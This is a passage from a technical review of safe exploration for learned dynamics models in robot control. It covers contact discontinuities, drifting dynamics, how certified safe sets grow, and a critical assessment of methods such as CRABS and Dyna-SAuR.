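All these methods depend on gradual change, and contact breaks that assumption. Take a robot's foot that is falling at 1 metre per second, with a controller that acts every 0.01 seconds. In one step the foot falls about 1.05 centimetres. From a height of 1.06 centimetres it is still in the air after the step, moving at about 1.1 metres per second. From 1.04 centimetres it hits the ground and stops. A difference of 0.02 centimetres in height changes the next velocity by 1.1 metres per second, a slope of 5,500 per second. Heights closer together on either side of the threshold give steeper slopes still, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. (Real ground gives way slightly, which makes the constant finite but very large.)

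A model of free fall perfectly fits data collected only while a foot is in the air. A Lipschitz constant estimated from these data is close to zero, a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel has low predictive uncertainty just above the ground, and the networks in an ensemble probably all predict that the foot will continue through the floor. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that in a discontinuous system, even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

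The procedure in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* may detect the problem, but only after the data include some landings. Sampled pairs with one point on each side of the contact then produce very large slopes, and the method reports failure if the estimate of L reaches 1 or the maxima do not fit the distribution.

The best remedy is to tell the agent where the ground is. It can then fit one model for the foot in the air and another for the foot on the ground, and compute each model's error bound only from that model's data. At heights where the foot might or might not land within the next step, the confidence set has to contain both outcomes, and the certificate has to hold for both. This approach would still fail at an unexpected kerb, because the agent would switch models at the wrong height.

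Engineers struggle to simulate some systems accurately, which is a reason to learn a model of them. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues give tasks with a lot of contact as an example. Ensembles can work in such tasks even without a proof. Eisele and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated two-legged walker, and it failed far less often than the methods they compared it with.

### Dynamics that change over time

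A motor weakens as it wears, and a robot handles differently once it picks up a load. Suppose the pendulum's motor could once accelerate the pole by 6 radians per second squared, and can now accelerate it by only 5. The old data cover the right states but no longer show how the pole moves. At full torque, the old model's velocity error is 0.05 radians per second after one step.

A Lipschitz bound does not grow in this case, since the distance to the nearest old data point may be zero. A Gaussian process has low uncertainty wherever it has old measurements, and each further old measurement lowers it. An ensemble trained on nine parts old data and one part new learns an average strength of about 5.9, and its members all learn nearly the same value. If they also estimate noise, they fit the difference between old and new measurements as noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts the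 true value three standard deviations from the average. UPSi's ratio would rise, because the noise estimate has gone up. UPSi's theory assumes that the trusted set only grows, which rules out changes of this kind.

Keeping only the next states that every earlier model allowed makes the problem worse, because an old confidence set may exclude what the system now does. But if the old and new sets don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong for the current system, so the agent can use an empty intersection as an alarm. For example, an old range of 5.9 to 6.1 for the motor's strength doesn't overlap with a new range of 4.9 to 5.1.

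If the system changes slowly and the designer knows a limit on the rate, the agent can add a term to its error bound for the age of each measurement. Suppose the motor's strength can fall by at most 0.1 radians per second squared per hour. The error bound for a measurement taken five hours ago then grows by 0.5 radians per second squared, or 0.025 radians per second for each step. In a Gaussian process, the agent can add time as an input, so that uncertainty grows with age as it does with distance. As the data age, the certified set shrinks unless the agent keeps collecting new data.

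To handle sudden changes in the dynamics, the agent needs to check during operation whether each measured next state falls inside the confidence set it computed beforehand. If the state falls outside, the agent switches to a backup policy. The quadrotor that retreated when researchers switched on a fan used this kind of check. The check responds only after the first wrong prediction, so the system needs enough margin to stay safe for at least one step with a false bound. The backup policy also has to work under the new dynamics, and a policy designed for a motor strength of 6 may fail at a strength of 5.

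## How data collection enlarges the certified set, and where growth stops

Luo and Ma expect the certified set to grow from round to round, because data collected inside it also tighten the error bounds just outside. If the margin condition then holds for a larger set, the agent certifies that set, collects data in the new part and repeats.

### Several rounds in one dimension

Take again the system whose next state is g(x) = x/2 + x³/2. Suppose the agent has certified the interval |x| ≤ 0.300 and its data give an error bound of 0.01 everywhere in it. Beyond the edge cₙ of the last certified interval, the bound rises with slope k:

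e(x) = 0.01 + k(|x| − cₙ).

The next interval extends to the largest c that meets the margin condition at its edge:

(c − c³)/2 ≥ 0.01 + k(c − cₙ).

The agent then collects data up to this new edge, which lowers the bound to 0.01 there too.

| Round | Certified edge with k = 0.5 | Certified edge with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.654 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 0.552 |
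| 4 | 0.974 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.723 |

Both columns approach 0.990, which is also the largest c for a bound of 0.01 everywhere. The slope k affects only how fast they approach it. The edge reaches 0.974 in four rounds with k = 0.5 and in thirteen with k = 2. Near the limit, each round closes about two thirds of the remaining gap with k = 0.5 and about one third with k = 2.

The limit depends on the error that remains at visited states. As growth slows, c approaches cₙ and the term with k shrinks to zero, leaving only the 0.01 bound on the error at visited states. If that bound were 0.05, both columns would approach 0.946.

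In this example, the agent never needs useful predictions far outside its data. While it has certified only |x| ≤ 0.300, its model could be useless at 0.9. Predictions just outside the data don't have to be very accurate either. In the first round with k = 0.5, the error bound at the new edge is 0.187, almost 19 times the bound at visited states. The certificate still holds because the system moves inward by 0.187 in one step from there.

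The bound has to rise gradually. At 0.300 the system moves inward by 0.1365, which leaves 0.1265 to spare after subtracting the error at visited states. If the bound jumped by more than that just outside the interval, as it might where a robot's foot could hit the ground, the agent could not take even a small step outward.

### Data from the edge of the set

The example assumes that the agent gets data from the whole certified interval in every round. A stabilising policy doesn't provide such data by itself, because it moves the system away from the edge and towards zero. From 0.300, the next states are 0.164, 0.084 and 0.042. A long run therefore gives many measurements near zero and very few near the edge, where the agent needs them.

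If the data never extend beyond |x| = 0.1, the bound stays at 0.01 + k(|x| − 0.1), and the certified interval stops growing at 0.431 with k = 0.5 and at 0.126 with k = 2. The rate k at which the bound grows outside the data then determines how far the interval can grow as well as how fast. Luo and Ma's argument therefore requires the agent to visit the newly certified states.

An agent can collect data near the edge of the certified set by restarting there, if someone can place the system in those states. It can also take exploratory actions that push the system outward, after checking that each one is safe.

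### Growth with a fixed policy

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, studied the cycle for a policy that stays the same throughout. The system runs in continuous time. The agent has a rough model, a Lyapunov function v and a small initial region where the policy is known to work, and it models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process. Since the rate of change of v depends linearly on that unknown part, the Gaussian process also gives a mean and an uncertainty for this rate. Each round has four steps:

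1. At every point of a grid, compute an upper confidence bound on the rate of change of v.
2. Find the largest level c such that this bound is below −Lτ at every grid point in the level set. Here τ measures the spacing of the grid, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the rate of change of v.
3. Within the level set, drive the system to the state where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Measure how the state changes there, and update the Gaussian process.

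Step 3 concentrates measurements where the agent knows least, so that data doesn't accumulate in the centre. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that measuring only near the boundary of the level set could use data more efficiently without losing the guarantees. They assume that some controller can drive the system to the chosen state while keeping it inside the region of attraction.

The test used a simulated pendulum that cannot recover once it leans more than 30 degrees. The rough model was linear, had no friction and used a mass of 0.10 kilograms instead of 0.15, which made the motor seem one and a half times as strong as it was. The region of attraction computed from this model alone included unsafe states. The learning algorithm started from leans of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimate was larger than this initial set but still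 inside the true region. Part of the remaining gap came from the margin Lτ, so a finer grid would have enlarged the estimate without any new data.

### Changing the policy as well

The 2017 discrete-time algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues also improves the policy. A better policy can have a larger region of attraction than could be established for the old one with any amount of data. Changing the policy also changes which actions' effects the agent has to predict.

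For each state and action, the algorithm computes an interval for v at the next state. The interval is centred on v at the predicted next state and extends L_v βσ to either side, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The algorithm intersects this interval with all the earlier ones, so the upper end u(s, a) never rises from one round to the next. A state-action pair that passes the safety check therefore passes in every later round.

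Next comes the *grid check*. For every grid point s in the level set, the algorithm requires

u(s, π(s)) < v(s) − L_Δ τ, with L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Every state is within τ of a grid point, and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The formula for L_Δ adds how much v can differ between a grid point and a nearby state to how much it can differ between their next states. The first difference is at most L_v τ. For the second, the states differ by up to τ and the policy's actions by up to L_π τ, so the next states can differ by up to L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and their values of v by up to L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ.

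In the cubic system, take v(x) = |x|. The policy is already built in, so L_π is 0, and the slope of g is at most 2, so L_Δ is 3. With τ = 0.01, the grid margin is 0.03. If the error bound is 0.01, the check passes only for |x| between 0.081 and 0.957, compared with 0.020 and 0.990 without the grid margin. Because v can decrease only slightly near zero, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the initial intervals so that the initial safe pairs always pass. Here, the agent would have to know in advance that its policy works for |x| up to 0.081.

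A finer grid reduces the margin but takes more computation. Halving τ doubles the number of grid points for one state variable and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten. For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest varying the grid spacing between regions. Any earlier certified policy remains safe to use during the computation.

After choosing the policy and the level c, the algorithm chooses an experiment. It considers each state in the level set together with every action that satisfies u(s, a) ≤ c and so keeps the system in the set. This condition is weaker than the grid check because the action may raise v as long as the next state is still in the set, from which the certified policy can bring the system back. The algorithm picks the state and action with the widest interval, drives the system to that state with the certified policy, tries the action and adds the measurement to the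 data.

In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict the experiments to actions close to those the current policy would take. Data about very different actions are unlikely to enlarge the level set soon, because the policy changes only a little in each round.

### What full exploration means

Safety alone would be easy to guarantee for an agent that never explores. Theorem 4 in the 2017 paper therefore adds a statement about growth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following hold together:

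- Every certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy.
- No experiment takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number of measurements, the agent has found at least every safe state-action pair that an oracle would find.

The *oracle* is a hypothetical agent that starts from the same initial safe set as the real agent. Within its current safe set, it knows the next value of v to within ε, and it always picks the best allowed policy. It uses the same Lipschitz constants to extend its knowledge to nearby pairs, and repeats until its safe set stops growing. The real agent can't do better than an oracle with ε = 0, because even perfect knowledge of the safe set doesn't reveal what happens far outside it.

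In the proof, the agent keeps measuring the most uncertain points in the safe set. If the set stays the same for long enough, the uncertainty everywhere inside it falls below the required level. Then either the set grows or the agent has explored, to the chosen accuracy, everything it can safely reach. The set can grow only a finite number of times because the grid is finite. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses the same argument for tuning a robot's control parameters.

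This worst-case count allows for each growth step adding only one state-action pair. The number of measurements is divided by two slowly growing terms, and the required value of this ratio is proportional to the number of pairs and to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

"Full exploration" means that the agent matches the oracle. The oracle's set may still be much smaller than the set of viable states, because the oracle is limited to the same Lyapunov function, grid and Lipschitz constants. For the proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues also consider a finite set of exploratory actions and let the agent extend its safe set using only the Lipschitz constant. In the cubic system with τ = 0.01, that rule would move the set's edge from 0.300 to only 0.332 in the first round. The practical algorithm lets the Gaussian process extrapolate instead, which keeps the safety guarantee but gives up the guarantee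 of full exploration.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical algorithm on a simulated pendulum, with a small neural network as the policy. The first policy, which came from their simplified model, was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was considerably larger but still inside the true stable region. The new policy also controlled the pendulum much better, and the pole never fell during learning.

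The theorem does not cover this result because the shortcut β = 2 gives only per-state probabilities, and this weakness grows with the number of rounds. With β = 2 and normally distributed errors, the true value lies above the upper end of a given interval about 2.3% of the time. If an algorithm intersects the intervals from 50 updates, one such miss permanently excludes the true value. The probability of at least one miss at a given state would be about 68% if errors in different updates were independent. It should be lower in practice because successive models share most of their data, but it can't be below the 2.3% for a single update.

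The experiment shows that the cycle can work with little data on a system with two state variables. But it is a single demonstration on one pendulum, so it does not show how often the shortcut would fail.

### When there is no safe first experiment

The cycle needs a safe point to start from, because very small intervals can fail the margin condition. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) calls an initial safe point "unavoidable".

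*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test of whether a starting state is safe for one class of systems. In these systems, the next state is an unknown matrix A times the current state, and the agent knows only that A lies in some set described by linear inequalities. Linear inequalities also define the permitted states. In each experiment, the agent chooses a starting state and observes the next one. It may use a starting state only if every matrix that fits the data so far would make the next state a permitted one.

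Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm searches for a safe starting state that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. Each measurement from such a state adds information about the matrix A, and with n state variables, n such measurements determine A completely. If no such state exists and more than one matrix still fits the data, safe learning is impossible, because the outcome of every remaining safe experiment can already be predicted from the earlier ones and so cannot enlarge the safe set. The algorithm provably succeeds whenever any safe method could.

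In a small invented example, the state has two components that must each stay between −1 and 1, and the next state is (0.5x₁, bx₂) with an unknown b ≥ 0. If the agent knows no upper limit on b, any start with x₂ ≠ 0 might lead outside this square, so the agent can certify only starts with x₂ = 0. From those starts, the next x₂ is 0 whatever b is, so the agent can't learn b. If the agent knows that b is at most 4, it can start with x₂ = 0.25 and learn b from one exact measurement. If b turns out to be 0.8, the agent can certify the whole square at once.

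More generally, an agent can always learn a linear system safely if it has bounds on every entry of A and the zero state lies well inside the permitted region. The agent can then start so close to zero that no matrix within those bounds moves the state out of the region.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both components of the state must stay between 1 and 3, and the agent knows only a range for each of the four entries of the matrix A. At first, (1, 1) is the only starting state that is safe for every possible A. A measurement there determines two of the entries and gives an equation relating the other two. The agent then knows that a whole region is safe, including (2, 1), and a second measurement at that state determines the rest of A. An agent that had to choose both starting states in advance could not safely learn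 A, because only (1, 1) is known to be safe at the start.

In this example, the safe set grows from a point to a region in one round because the agent knows that the system is linear. One measurement then restricts the dynamics everywhere, not just near the measured point.

"Safe" means less here than it does for a certified set, because the algorithm checks only the next state. The system could be unable to recover from that state, and the method relies on restarting the system for each experiment. But if no agent can learn safely by this weak standard, none can by a stricter one, because requiring safety for more steps never enlarges the set of safe starting states. The 2023 paper also covers safety for all future time, assuming every allowed matrix is stable, and shows that a single trajectory is then usually enough to learn A.

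### Errors that more data cannot remove

Measurement noise changes what the agent records but not what the system does. Averaging reduces this noise if it is unbiased and independent across measurements. Lowering the error at visited states from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 25 times as many measurements, and in the cubic system this moves the limit from 0.946 to 0.990. Another 25-fold increase would lower the error to 0.002 but move the limit only to about 0.998.

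A *disturbance* affects the system itself, for example when a gust of wind hits a drone. The certificate has to allow for it at every step, even after the agent has learned the dynamics perfectly. In the cubic system, a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts like an error bound of 0.1 that never shrinks, so the certified edge cannot pass 0.879.

Measurement noise does less harm if the agent knows the form of the dynamics. In the system with the unknown b = 0.8, suppose the agent knows only that b is at most 1,000 and that each measurement has an error of up to 0.01. It has to start with x₂ = 0.001, where the noise is much larger than the effect being measured, but the measurement still lowers the limit on b to 20.8. The agent can then start at a larger x₂, where the noise matters less. A second measurement at 0.048 reduces the limit to about 1.22, and a third at 0.82 reduces it to about 0.82.

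Ahmadi and colleagues also study systems with an unknown nonlinear part. The agent knows only that this part never exceeds some size γ. For a system with four state variables, they chose 30 safe starting states one after the other, and the safe set grew as the agent learned the linear part. But it could not outgrow the set that would be safe if the agent knew the linear part exactly and only the bound γ on the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part may change arbitrarily between neighbouring states here, so measuring it at one state does not help predict it at the next. Before any measurements, the safe set they computed was smaller for larger γ. γ plays the same role as the 0.01 in the cubic example, except that collecting data does not reduce it.

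### States the agent cannot reach

The exploration theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state in its certified set. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit every safe exploration method in practice. Their 2016 paper suggests choosing each measurement only from states that are both certified and safely reachable.

Some states are viable but unreachable for an agent that starts with the pendulum upright and at rest. Luo and Ma's upright task starts in one such state, at a lean of 0.3 radians with a speed of 0.9 radians per second towards the vertical. A pole without friction follows the same equation when time runs backwards, so if the agent could bring the pole safely from upright rest to that state, it could also bring a pole at the same lean, moving outward at 0.9 radians per second, safely back to rest. But at that lean the motor can stop outward motion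 only up to about 0.42 radians per second, so the agent can't reach the starting state without letting the pole fall.

If such a state is in the certified set, its error bound has to come from extrapolation in every round. More data from other states can improve the bound but never replaces a measurement at that state. The designer can leave such states out of the set or place the system in them by hand.

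The agent's goal can also keep it from collecting the right data. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* is the search for the best parameter setting without ever trying an unsafe one. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a search rule that samples the border of the safe set only while the best setting might lie near it. Once this seems unlikely, the rule samples only inside the set for a long time, which effectively stops the set from growing, even if the true optimum lies outside. A rule that rewards only exploration needlessly keeps reducing the uncertainty on the border to very low values after the set has stopped growing. The paper's method combines the two rules.

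### Safe regions with unsafe states between them

A certified set that grows from a single starting point can't cross a gap that the agent is unable to certify. *BOATS* (2024) illustrates this with SafeOpt, the search algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues tested. The algorithm adjusts one parameter between 0 and 16 to minimize a function. The parameter is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best value is at 14. SafeOpt starts in the first safe range and finds the best value there, but never reaches the second.

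Such an algorithm can explore at most the connected part of the safe set that contains its starting point, and it may not reach all of that part. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* searches along one straight line at a time to save computation, and notes that this can fail in a U-shaped safe set, where a straight line towards the best point may pass through unsafe points.

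A narrow band where the system barely moves inward can also stop growth, even if every state in it is viable. Suppose the inward movement at some distance from the centre is smaller than the model's error at visited states. Any set whose edge lies in this band fails the margin condition, so the agent can't cross the band in small steps. It can get past only if its error bounds stay tight far enough outside the data to certify, in a single round, a set that contains the whole band.

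*GoSafe* (2021) presents a method for moving between disconnected safe sets of policy parameters. It first learns which states its known policies can recover from. It then tries parameters from anywhere in the parameter space, including ones that might be unsafe, but always starts from a safe state and keeps a backup policy ready to take over. If it tried them earlier, with few known backup policies, it would have to interrupt many of the experiments.

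The method works because an agent can switch from one set of policy parameters to a distant one without trying those in between. A robot can't skip states this way in continuous time, because it has to pass through every state on its path. If unsafe states completely surround the certified set, the only way to learn about states beyond them is to start the robot there. Even then, the method by Berkenkamp and colleagues couldn't represent two separate regions, because it assumes a Lyapunov function with connected level sets.

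### Starting without a feasible certificate

In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023), Capone, Cosner and colleagues drop the requirement of a safe initial policy. Their agent has a control barrier function h but may have no model of the dynamics. At first, its uncertainty is so large that no action provably keeps h high enough, which makes the certificate *infeasible*. The agent must learn enough to find a safe action before the system reaches the boundary of the set where h ≥ 0.

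While no action passes the check, the agent chooses the action with the highest plausible rate of change of h, which is the predicted rate plus the uncertainty. The usual rule subtracts the uncertainty. If the action works as hoped, it moves the system away from the boundary. If not, the measurement corrects the model, and the agent tries another action.

In their proof, Capone and colleagues assume that every state has an action that meets the exact condition by some margin ε. Whenever no action passes the check, the uncertainty term at the chosen action must be at least ε/2. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty, so this can happen at most ΔN times.

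The agent also has to take these ΔN measurements before the system can reach the boundary. Capone and colleagues assume a known limit on the system's speed, which limits how fast h can fall. If h is 1 and can fall by at most 10 per second, the system needs at least 0.1 seconds to reach the boundary. If ΔN is 1,000, the agent then has to measure and refit its model every 0.0001 seconds.

They simulated a car that had to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with no prior model, and a quadrotor with a partly known one. In both cases they set the time between measurements to 0.00001 seconds instead of using the theorem's value of ΔN, which can be very conservative. After about 6 seconds, the car's controller found safe actions without further exploration, and the quadrotor's did so after about 2. Neither system left its safe set. In further tests with 100 different starting states, the method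 sometimes failed when they limited the measurement rate, though less often than random actions did.

The method doesn't need a known safe policy, but it does need a valid control barrier function, which may be just as hard to obtain. Such a function guarantees that every state in the set has a safe action, so the designer has to know which states are viable before the agent knows the dynamics. The barrier function h is also fixed, and the agent stops exploring as soon as it can compute a safe action. Capone and colleagues note that further exploration might let the system operate closer to the boundary, but they leave this to future work.

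## Experiments with neural network models

The exploration theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues requires a grid over the states, which becomes impractical beyond a few state variables. Neural networks can model larger systems, but the methods below have no proof that covers the whole learning process. Most of the evidence for them comes from counting accidents during training. In one case, researchers also measured the model's error directly.

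### How CRABS learns a certificate

Luo and Ma call their algorithm CRABS, short for Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect data with a noisy version of the certified policy.
2. Retrain an ensemble of five networks, whose five mean predictions form the confidence set.
3. Train another network that defines the barrier certificate h.
4. Train the policy to earn more reward while h still certifies it.

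The certificate in step 3 has the form

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(q(s) − q(s₀))) − B(s),

where q is the network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a penalty that is near zero on safe states and above 1 on unsafe ones. The logarithm is always positive, so h is negative wherever B is at least 1. At the starting state the logarithm equals 0.69, which makes h about 0.31 whatever the network computes. Training therefore only has to deal with the third requirement, that no predicted next state lies outside the certified set.

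The algorithm searches the certified set for the state s whose predicted next state s′ has the lowest value of h. If h(s′) is negative, the certificate fails at s. A training step then raises h at s′, which brings s′ into the set. If s lies on the edge of the set, the step also lowers h at s, which pushes s out. A repair can therefore make the set larger or smaller.

The search is difficult because the violation can have many local peaks. Luo and Ma keep 10,000 candidate states and move them by a random walk that favours larger violations. The randomness keeps the candidates spread out, whereas plain gradient ascent would send many of them to the same peak. Since h changes little in one training step, the candidates from one step are a good starting point for the next.

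The training objective includes a term that discourages the set from shrinking but does not directly reward expanding it. This term is an average over the candidates and has a weight of only 0.001.

While collecting data, the agent draws 100 noisy actions at each step and falls back on the certified policy if none of them passes the certificate's check. In one task, the agent instead proposes uniformly random actions in two of the six episodes per round, so the dynamics model must make useful predictions for actions far from the policy's own.

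### Four tasks and no falls

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks, which use either a pendulum, with two state variables, or a cart with a pole on it, with four.

| Task | System | Unsafe when | Reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | pendulum | lean above 1.5 radians | a vertical pole |
| Tilt | pendulum | lean above 1.5 radians | a lean of 0.41 radians |
| Move | cart and pole | lean above 0.2 radians, or cart more than 0.9 from the centre | a cart far from the centre |
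| Swing | cart and pole | lean above 1.5 radians, or cart more than 0.9 from the centre | a large lean |

In every task except Upright, the best behaviour takes the system close to states that are unsafe or irrecoverable.

Luo and Ma compared CRABS with four other learning algorithms and ran each algorithm four times per task. Soft actor-critic, a widely used general method, and constrained policy optimisation both started from a safe policy. Recovery RL and SQRL instead received 40,000 steps of recorded data, and the unsafe episodes in that data were left out of their totals. CRABS had no unsafe episodes in any of its 16 runs, while the other methods had many, up to several hundred. When Luo and Ma raised the penalty for a violation from 30 to 100 while tuning soft actor-critic, it still had about 167 violations, and its total reward could stay below 2 after a million steps. With the smaller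 penalty, soft actor-critic earned the highest reward of the five methods on Move and Swing.

The count for CRABS excludes the preparation before its main training. Luo and Ma obtained the initial policy by running soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps, testing it every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe version. Soft actor-critic had many falls in the comparison, so this stage probably had some too. For the two cart tasks, they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories from noisy versions of the initial policy. CRABS therefore began these tasks with a model already trained on a fair amount of data from states near its first policy.

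Four runs per task is also a small sample. A method that failed in half of its runs would produce four runs without a failure 6% of the time. A method that failed in 10% of runs on every task would complete all 16 runs without one about 19% of the time. Each run contains many episodes, so the results put a tighter limit on the failure rate per episode, but they cannot show that the rate is zero.

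### What the growing set shows about local accuracy

Luo and Ma cite a figure for the Move task to support the claim that local extrapolation suffices. It shows the certified set and the disagreement among the five networks after 0, 5, 10 and 15 rounds. The set grows, and the region of low disagreement spreads outward from the states around the initial policy.

This is what one would expect if better predictions near the data enlarged the set. But the term that discourages shrinking may also contribute, because it helps to preserve any gain from one round to the next. The first certificate may also have been smaller than the first model allowed, so the set could have grown for several rounds because the certificate network had more time to train, even if the model did not improve. Changes in the policy from round to round may also have enlarged the set.

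Luo and Ma cite the same figure to show that the set grows as the model improves and, elsewhere, to show the value of the term against shrinking. Both the improving model and the term may contribute to the growth, but the paper and its appendix report no experiment that separates their effects. One could run CRABS without the term, or keep the term and stop updating the dynamics model after the first round. If the set still grew as much without model updates, better local predictions could not be the cause.

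The figure shows the largest distance between any two of the five predictions, not the model's error, and the action is fixed at zero instead of being chosen by the policy. The networks' predictions can be close together and still be wrong, as in the straight-line example for the pendulum. Luo and Ma used a simulator, so they could have compared the predictions with the true next states throughout the certified set.

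The absence of falls shows that the agent's trajectories were safe, but it is only indirect evidence that the certificate is correct. The certificate could be wrong in a part of the set that the agent never visited. A stricter test would start the simulator from many random states in the set and follow the certified policy from each one. Luo and Ma do not report such a test.

One variant of CRABS shows that the certificate matters. Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handcrafted function and skipped step 3, but still learned the dynamics model and the policy. This agent earned little reward and had many violations. The handcrafted function was positive at the start and negative on unsafe states, but it did not necessarily meet the third requirement. Its set could therefore include irrecoverable states, and Luo and Ma suggest that the safeguard sometimes had no action that would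 keep the system inside. A learned model was not enough to prevent accidents when the set was unsuitable. The experiment does not show how accurate the model has to be, because both variants learned their models in the same way.

### Violations the search can miss

Luo and Ma say they do not provide end-to-end guarantees, and several steps of CRABS could allow a false certificate. One is the use of a confidence set that consists of only five predictions.

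The search for violations can also miss regions where the certificate fails. If such a region took up one ten-thousandth of the certified set, 10,000 candidates spread at random would all miss it with a probability of about 37%. The random walk improves the odds of finding a violation that rises gradually towards its peak, but helps little with a small, isolated peak. The search quickly becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Arranged in a regular grid, 10,000 points would provide 100 values per variable for the pendulum and 10 for the cart, but fewer than two for a system with 17 variables.

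Finding no violation does not prove that none exists, and the algorithm doesn't require the search to find none. Luo and Ma's pseudocode trains h for a fixed number of iterations and then moves on, without rejecting h if violations remain. Step 4 then changes the policy, and only the same incomplete search checks that h still certifies the new policy.

The penalty B also leaves a small gap. Luo and Ma state in their appendix that B equals 1 at the safety limit, but their printed formula for the pendulum, 100(|θ|/1.5 − 1), is zero at the limit of 1.5 radians and reaches 1 only at 1.515 radians. Taken literally, the formula does not force h to be negative between those angles. A designer could close this gap by moving the limit slightly inward.

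An exhaustive check would prevent missed violations, but the model could still be wrong. Luo and Ma describe a method by Anderson and colleagues (2020) that converts a neural policy into a simpler symbolic one and verifies it automatically, but this method starts with a calibrated model instead of learning one. CRABS is already slow on small systems. One run on a single graphics processor takes about 12 hours for three of the tasks and about 60 hours for Swing, including 33 hours to learn the certificate.

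Luo and Ma chose small systems so that a failure to learn the dynamics would not be confused with a failure of the safety method. In larger systems, they found it harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated, even on states like those in the training data. Local accuracy may be enough in principle, but an agent may struggle to achieve it in a large system.

### Dyna-SAuR: uncertainty as a kind of failure

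Eisele and colleagues handle a larger system with Dyna-SAuR, a method whose safety filter avoids both failures and uncertain predictions. In each round, they first retrain the dynamics model, an ensemble of seven networks. The filter then learns entirely from runs simulated in that model. Finally, a new control policy learns with the filter switched on, and its 40,000 steps in the environment become training data for the next round's model.

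In each simulated step, the filter earns one point if the state is safe and the ensemble is confident. The run ends with a penalty of 100 as soon as either condition fails, so an uncertain prediction incurs the same penalty as a fall. Points and penalties are discounted by 1% per step, which gives the filter a horizon of about 100 steps. The expected total score also implies a lower limit on the expected time until failure. For example, an expected total of zero means the filter keeps the simulated system safe for at least 69 steps on average, provided the filter's estimate of the total is correct.

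In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions and permits only those on one side. When the action is a single number a between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number u in the same range. An output of 0.75 permits only a ≥ 0.5, an output of −0.75 permits only a ≤ −0.5, and an output near zero permits almost every action. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. A small penalty on the size of u discourages unnecessary restrictions.

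Dyna-SAuR stops training its filter when the average length of simulated test runs no longer improves, so a filter that still fails in some of them can go into use. It does not construct a certified set. Eisele and colleagues concentrate the training on difficult situations by starting many simulated runs from states shortly before an earlier failure. In the cart version, these states are 10 to 50 steps before the failure.

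The experiments used ten random seeds on two tasks, CartPole and Walker. In CartPole, a cart had to reach a goal at position 4.1 without passing 4.8 or letting its pole lean more than 0.42 radians. Walker is a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions. It failed if its height left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso tilted more than 0.9 radians. The height limit makes planning ahead important, because once the robot jumps too hard, no action in the air can prevent a violation.

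Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed on CartPole. On both CartPole and Walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three methods it was compared with. It had the best control performance of the safe methods on CartPole and performed similarly to PPO-Lagrangian, an established safe method, on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a similar model but has no safety mechanism, earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

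Some of Dyna-SAuR's safety comes from the design of the filter. When Eisele and colleagues replaced the filter's way of describing the boundary with an older one, the agent could no longer learn a reliable filter. Failures also increased when they no longer started simulated runs from difficult states. Neither change affected how the agent learns the dynamics, so an adequate model does not guarantee an adequate filter. They did not test a filter that ignores uncertainty, so the experiments don't show how many failures the agent avoided by staying in the confident region.

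### Measuring the error in the confident region

Unlike Luo and Ma, Eisele and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the true next states. They took the models from the first five rounds of one CartPole run and examined two slices through the four-dimensional state space. One slice varied the cart's position and velocity with the pole upright and at rest. The other varied the pole's angle and angular velocity with the cart at rest in the centre. They tried the same 32 random actions in each of the 81 × 81 states in each slice.

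The model's error was below 0.01 for every tested combination of state and action in the confident region. The region was conservative, since the model was accurate over a considerably larger area. As the agent collected more data, the confident region expanded and the error inside it remained low.

Their plot alone would be weaker evidence, because it marks a state as accurately modelled if the error averaged over the 32 actions is below 0.01, and an average can hide a large error for a dangerous action. If 31 actions had an error of 0.001 and one had an error of 0.2, the average would be about 0.007. The statement about every tested combination rules this out for the 32 actions in the confident region, but not for actions between them.

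The check supports the idea that an agent can learn an accurate model in a limited region and recognise where that region is. But each slice holds two of the four variables at zero, so neither includes the states the task requires, in which the cart approaches the goal quickly with a leaning pole and then brakes. An error below 0.01 also may not be small enough to satisfy the margin condition.

### Initial data and slow growth on Walker

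Eisele and colleagues did not repeat the accuracy check on Walker. The evidence that the model was accurate enough there is that the robot rarely failed, even though its feet repeatedly strike the ground.

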